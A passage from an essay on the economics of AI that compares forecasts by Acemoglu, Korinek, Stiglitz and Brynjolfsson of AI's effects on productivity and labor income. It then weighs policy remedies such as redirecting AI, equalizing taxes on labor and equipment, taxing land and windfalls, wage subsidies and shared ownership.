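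Power could also shift substantially even if total labor income remained stable. Owners of capital receive two-thirds as much as workers without AI, but about 1.2 times as much in the extreme scenario. If wealth brings political influence, as Brynjolfsson argues, the owners' influence would grow. Cognitive workers would also find it hard to bargain because almost one in five of them would be unemployed, while electricians could ask for more than they can now.

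### Acemoglu's smaller forecast

Acemoglu expects much smaller effects. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. Published ratings suggested that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that it would pay to automate only 23 percent of such tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments with customer-service agents and writers, AI saved about 27 percent of labor costs on average, or roughly 15 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. He lowered this estimate to about 0.55 percent because the experiments involved fairly easy tasks.

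Few economists dispute Acemoglu's method of multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average savings per task. Korinek and colleagues use the same theorem, but in their substantial scenario AI reaches 12 percent of tasks by 2030 and saves more on each than Acemoglu assumes. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares forecasts, reports that Acemoglu's forecast is 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year, while an Anthropic estimate that uses the same framework is 0.7 to 1.8 points. The Anthropic figure depends on time savings estimated from conversations with Claude, which imply that people work about five times as fast with AI. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35 to 57 percent, based on field trials, so the Anthropic estimate may be too high even if Acemoglu's is too low.

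In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise productivity by 0.55 percent over a decade, profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In an essay the following month, published in translation by the Chinese site Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he compared AI to speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little benefit from the technology for the next two decades.

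The Economist has objected that the 5 percent figure rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable, according to *Daron Acemoglu*, a machine-written summary of the magazine's articles on The world this wiki. In August 2026 the magazine published a broader attack on Acemoglu's work, including his pessimism about AI. He replied that it "feels like a hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*. A Project Syndicate commentary, reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, accused the magazine of using anonymous critics to weaken an opponent of the AI companies. That complaint about the article may be fair, but it doesn't support the 5 percent figure.

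The magazine has a point about the evidence. The AI in Acemoglu's experiments suggested replies to customers and drafted short texts. AI has since come close to matching industry professionals in the 2025 test that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Users also handed over the task entirely in about three quarters of the use of Claude through its programming interface. Acemoglu himself now writes that current models have "impressive capabilities", in posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

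Slow adoption is a better defense of Acemoglu's forecast than weak AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affects about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, three times what Acemoglu expected after ten years. But they assume that people use it only about one time in ten for those tasks, which comes to 1.4 percent of all work. Even their modest scenario, in which that share reaches 4 percent by 2030, would come close to his figure several years early.

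A small gain in productivity can still be bad for workers. Korinek and colleagues also modeled a case in which AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario but replaces people as often as in the extreme one, and capital grows slowly. Output in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating the cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gains, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

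## The remedies: redirecting AI, taxing its gains and sharing ownership

Acemoglu, Johnson and Brynjolfsson mainly want companies to build and buy different kinds of AI. Korinek and Stiglitz mainly want to tax the people who gain from AI, or to spread ownership of the assets that produce those gains. The two programs overlap, but some of their measures work against each other.

### Redirecting AI

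Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for US policy. They start with health care and education. Public money pays for 43 percent of health spending and 92 percent of school spending, so governments could ask for tools that let nurses and teachers do more. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could pay nurse practitioners for AI-assisted care. Officials would need technical advice to write such rules, so the plan includes a federal unit of AI specialists.

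A 2009 law rewarded hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Public money can therefore spread a technology quickly, but the people who use it don't necessarily benefit. Christine Sinsky and colleagues found in 2016 that doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

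The federal government also spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues would use some of it to study how to design AI that people work well with. They prefer prizes to contracts with detailed specifications, because officials don't have to guess the best design in advance. But most competitors would fail, and the economists are unsure whether American politics could tolerate so many failures at public expense.

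Other proposals would change who has power over the technology. Start-ups tend to build what the dominant AI companies want to buy, so stricter antitrust enforcement could make room for other products. Unions could help write rules on surveillance and untested AI at work. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners do some of the work of doctors, although they would gain by taking rents from doctors.

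Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to own their expertise, because companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their employees at work. The refinery technician could then refuse to help train an AI replacement. But the company needs records from only a few technicians, and if one sells, the others lose bargaining power. The right would give them more bargaining power if a union held it for all of them. In the July 2026 essay that 虎嗅网 published in translation, Acemoglu also proposes a market for expert data, subsidized demonstration projects and a tax on digital advertising.

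Brynjolfsson wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed anything people could do alone. Such benchmarks don't guarantee anyone a job, since a program that designs better drugs than any chemist would pass with or without a chemist's help. A benchmark for augmentation would have to compare a person using the AI with the AI alone and score only the difference.

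He also wants governments to provide training or subsidize it. A company may need to spend nine dollars on skills for every dollar it spends on machine learning, but workers can take those skills to a competitor, so companies train too little.

Brynjolfsson doubts that any official can say in advance which technologies augment people, so he prefers broad incentives to lists of approved products. He compares these incentives to a carbon tax. But a carbon tax works because anyone can measure the carbon in a ton of coal. There is no such measure of how much a program augments a worker, so the incentive has to reward something else, most obviously paying wages.

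### Taxes on workers and machines

Brynjolfsson illustrates how the tax system favors automation by imagining two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. He concludes that the company without employees pays far less tax in total. The table uses federal rates for 2026 and assumes that every employee is single and earns $100,000.

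| | 1,000 employees | No employees |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax at 21% | $210 million | $210 million |
| Payroll taxes | $15.3 million | 0 |
| Employees' income tax | $13.2 million | 0 |
| Total tax | $238.5 million | $210 million |
| Profit plus labor costs | $1,107.7 million | $1,000 million |
| Tax as a share of profit plus labor costs | 21.5% | 21.0% |

The first company and its staff pay 14 percent more tax, but they also produce more income, and as a share of income the difference is only half a percentage point. So the example shows that governments lose revenue when companies stop hiring, but not that the tax system favors automation.

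The bias is clearer when a person and a machine can do the same work. An employee costs the company $107,650 a year, including its share of payroll taxes, but takes home about $79,000. If a machine can do the job for $100,000 a year, the company saves money by switching. If the employee then finds no other work, the switch has used $100,000 of the economy's resources to replace someone who was willing to do the job for about $79,000.

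The top tax rates that Brynjolfsson gave for 2021, 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, still apply in 2026, and a 2025 law made the wage rate permanent. Owners can still postpone capital gains tax until they sell, and heirs still pay none on gains from before they inherited.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because a company pays 21 percent on its profits before its shareholders pay their own tax. Together with a 3.8 percent surcharge on investment income, the two taxes take about 40 percent of a fully taxed profit, close to the top rate on wages. But many profits are not fully taxed, and the 2025 law also made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

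Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate was at least 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. Acemoglu and colleagues want equal rates on hiring, training and equipment. In the 2020 study's model, the best possible rates would raise employment by about 4 percent but the labor share by only 0.8 percentage points, less than a tenth of its fall since 2000.

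### Taxing land, windfalls and rents

Korinek and Stiglitz look for taxes that raise money without reducing output, and land is the clearest case. In the example with 900 machines, rent on land rose from 10 to 72 while human pay fell from 60 to 43. A tax of about 27 percent on the landowners' gain would cover the workers' whole loss. The owners would still be much richer than before, and the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land. They couldn't pass the tax on to tenants, who already pay as much as the land is worth to them.

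The same reasoning applies to a windfall on buildings and equipment that already exist. When companies added the first ten machines, the owners of other capital gained 2.4 without doing anything, and workers lost 2.2. The government could take 2.2 from the owners and still leave them 0.2 better off than if nobody had invented the machines.

But the tax would have to distinguish old capital from new, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge is difficult. If it also applies to new buildings and equipment, companies will build fewer of them, and in the model workers' pay can't recover without that investment. A data center is hard to classify because its owner replaces the chips every few years. Investors who have paid one windfall tax may also expect another and invest less, whatever the government promises.

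Taxing successful innovators raises a similar problem. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have innovated much less if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is plausible for a founder, but less so for investors who back ten companies hoping that one succeeds, because a tax on the winner lowers their expected return on all ten.

Economists have known since the 1940s that a partial solution is to let companies deduct new investment immediately and then tax everything it earns. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and a company buys a server for $100. The deduction saves it $30 in tax, so the server costs it $70. If the server brings in $110 a year later, the company keeps $77, which is the same 10 percent return it would have earned without the tax. The tax doesn't discourage the purchase, but it collects money from older servers and from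 any rents. The United States already allows the immediate deduction. It also lets companies deduct much of their interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy for machines they buy with borrowed money. Korinek and Stiglitz would end the interest deduction.

A tax on land and windfalls would not redirect AI, because it would leave the return on a new machine, and so the incentive to automate, unchanged. Such a tax is appealing because it doesn't change decisions, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues want to change the incentive to automate. A government could combine the two approaches by cutting payroll taxes to encourage hiring and taxing rents to replace the revenue. It would have to raise a lot from rents, because payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue.

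In "Public Finance in the Age of AI", Korinek and Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia conclude that if AI displaced most human labor, consumption taxes could become governments' main source of revenue. These taxes reach owners of capital when they spend, even from old wealth, and do little to discourage investment. But they don't touch the wealth that owners keep and use for political influence, the kind that worries Brynjolfsson most.

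Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most output and use much of it themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, so governments would have to tax the systems. Like a forester deciding how many trees to cut, they would have to choose how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. Suppose the systems are worth $100 trillion and grow 10 percent a year. A tax that takes all the growth yields $10 trillion every year. A tax of 3 percent of their value yields only $3 trillion at first, but the systems keep growing and the revenue passes $10 trillion after 18 years. The best rate depends on how patient people are and on whether they could still make the systems or their owners pay after 18 years of growth.

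### Wage subsidies, patents and shares

Korinek and Stiglitz also propose wage subsidies, tax credits for low-paid workers and better pay in public services. Brynjolfsson supports such tax credits because they make hiring people more attractive. But wage subsidies cost more as machines improve. If a worker needs $20 an hour and a machine does the job for $15, a subsidy of $5 keeps the worker competitive. Once the machine costs $2, the subsidy has to be $18, and most of the worker's pay is a transfer. Korinek and Stiglitz think a subsidy may still be better than a basic income if people value work for its own sake, though they note that most retired people find meaning without a job.

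Shorter patents would spread the gains by letting competitors copy inventions sooner, but they might also slow innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz express the present value of workers' future income as

PDV = (1 − i)[1 − (1 − τ)b] / (r − g)

where current output is 1, i is the share of output that goes to investment, b is the share of the rest that innovators take, τ is the tax on innovators, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. Suppose i is 20 percent, b is 10 percent, r is 5 percent, g is 2 percent and there is no tax. Workers' future income is then worth 24 times current output. If shorter patents halve the innovators' share and reduce growth to 1.9 percent, it is worth 24.5. If growth falls to 1.8 percent, it is worth 23.75, and workers would have been better off with the longer patents. Nobody can predict the effect of patents on growth that precisely. Korinek and Stiglitz also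 point out that a company may stay dominant after its patents expire because so many people already use its product.

Giving people part of the ownership would share the gains more directly. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the public paid for much of the research behind AI and should share in the returns. They mention a proposal to give workers shares in companies, so that workers gain when owners do. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the income from about a sixth of all US capital would be enough to compensate the cognitive workers. Shares in their own employers would not work, because an accountant's former employer, for example, may not profit from AI. People might also sell their shares, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s, and ownership would soon be concentrated again.

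### Recognizing pro-worker AI

Critics with different politics complain that the plan to redirect AI lacks detail. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a left-wing defense of Acemoglu, calls his proposals "all too vague". In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Noah Smith sees the main idea of "Power and Progress" in the statement's call to steer AI to complement people. He did not sign it because he didn't want to endorse policies its organizers had yet to announce.

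Even a government that buys software for its own staff may not know whether the software is pro-worker or just labor-saving. The US patent office gave its examiners an AI tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one under review, and by June 2024 almost 80 percent of them had used at least one AI search feature. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because examiners can make deeper comparisons. But if it only makes them faster, it may save labor instead.

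A Chinese delivery app had a clearer success. Its developers added a chatbot that makes phone calls for drivers with impaired hearing, whose reviews then caught up with other drivers'. But the chatbot let more people do an existing task rather than creating a new one, a kind of change that Acemoglu and colleagues themselves classify as having mixed effects on workers.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans calls the nine directions a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies" with no clear connection to a market failure. The criticism is fair for the proposal to increase AI expertise in government, but not for the tax proposal, which addresses a measurable bias that can be corrected without deciding which products are pro-worker.

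Markets may also correct the shift from labor to capital a little on their own. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an older theory in which inventors turn from saving labor to saving capital or land as labor's share of costs falls. But they warn that wages might still be high enough to make it worth inventing machines that replace people entirely.

### Who decides

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered them. Acemoglu argued that if AI matters even half as much as its developers claim, democratic institutions should choose its direction. He did not think competition between companies or the good intentions of their leaders could replace public debate. He also rejected the view that politics is too polarized for such decisions, arguing that big challenges sometimes bring societies together.

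Gans agrees that the people who train AI impose their own preferences on everybody else. But he objects to another of Acemoglu's proposals, to keep AI within safe domains until people understand it better. Gans thinks this would have kept AI away from most of its present users and left experiments to a few organizations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, geekway takes a similar view and proposes a different letter, asking economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the ability to respond quickly to the problems AI brings.

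Waiting is reasonable when people can undo the harm, as when a company can withdraw a bad product. But workers who lose their bargaining power may have no way to win it back. That is a good reason to act early to protect it, even for someone who shares Gans's view of experiments.

Democratic control wouldn't always favor workers, though. Passengers greatly outnumber taxi drivers and might vote for cheap self-driving taxis. Kasy (2022), in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, specifies that the public should control the goals AI systems pursue, the data and the training process.

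汪 (2026), in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-class liberalism"), reviews Acemoglu's new book "What Happened to Liberal Democracy?" and calls its program a utopia. 汪 argues that workers won their rights through struggle and bargaining power, both of which have weakened since the 1980s, and that public deliberation can't replace them when the two sides are so unequal. Acemoglu can't easily dismiss this, since "Power and Progress" tells a similar history.

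### Whether redistribution would last

Brynjolfsson prefers augmentation largely because he doesn't trust promises of compensation. He cites free trade, where he thinks the winners broke their promise and the resulting anger helped bring back tariffs.

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, kept it small and let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. Compensation failed mostly because it was never large, rather than because those who gained from trade later took it away. Other countries did better. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1998 that countries more open to trade tended to have larger governments, which he saw as protection against the risks of trade. But those countries still needed their workers, so their experience is only partly reassuring about AI.

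Korinek and Stiglitz share some of Brynjolfsson's pessimism. They argue that innovators as a group would be wise to support redistribution, since workers who lose from AI have good reason to oppose AI. But each innovator has only a small effect on inequality, and gains more from avoiding taxes and lobbying for exemptions. Korinek and Stiglitz also think workers would be right not to believe innovators who promise to share their gains once they are rich enough.

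A reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review raises the question of whether redistribution could work if only 15 or 20 percent of people lost their jobs. It would be more affordable with fewer people to support, but a minority of that size can be outvoted. In 1996, when about one American in twenty received cash welfare for families with children, Congress replaced the legal entitlement with a fixed grant to the states. Congress has not adjusted the grant for inflation, which has since cut its value by about half.

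Payments to everyone have more voters supporting them, but governments can cut these too. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to the full amount. The fund, which the state constitution protects, survived. This suggests that ownership with strong legal protection would last longer than a yearly payment.

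Korinek and Stiglitz accept steering technology as a second-best measure when governments can't redistribute income directly. They also argue that private inventors may choose technologies that leave society worse off, and that governments could make innovation less labor-saving. Their disagreement with Acemoglu, Johnson and Brynjolfsson is therefore partly about how far to trust future governments to keep redistributing income. But steering protects workers only while people add something to what machines can do alone. Workers who want shares or constitutional guarantees have the best chance of getting them before that changes, while they can still strike.
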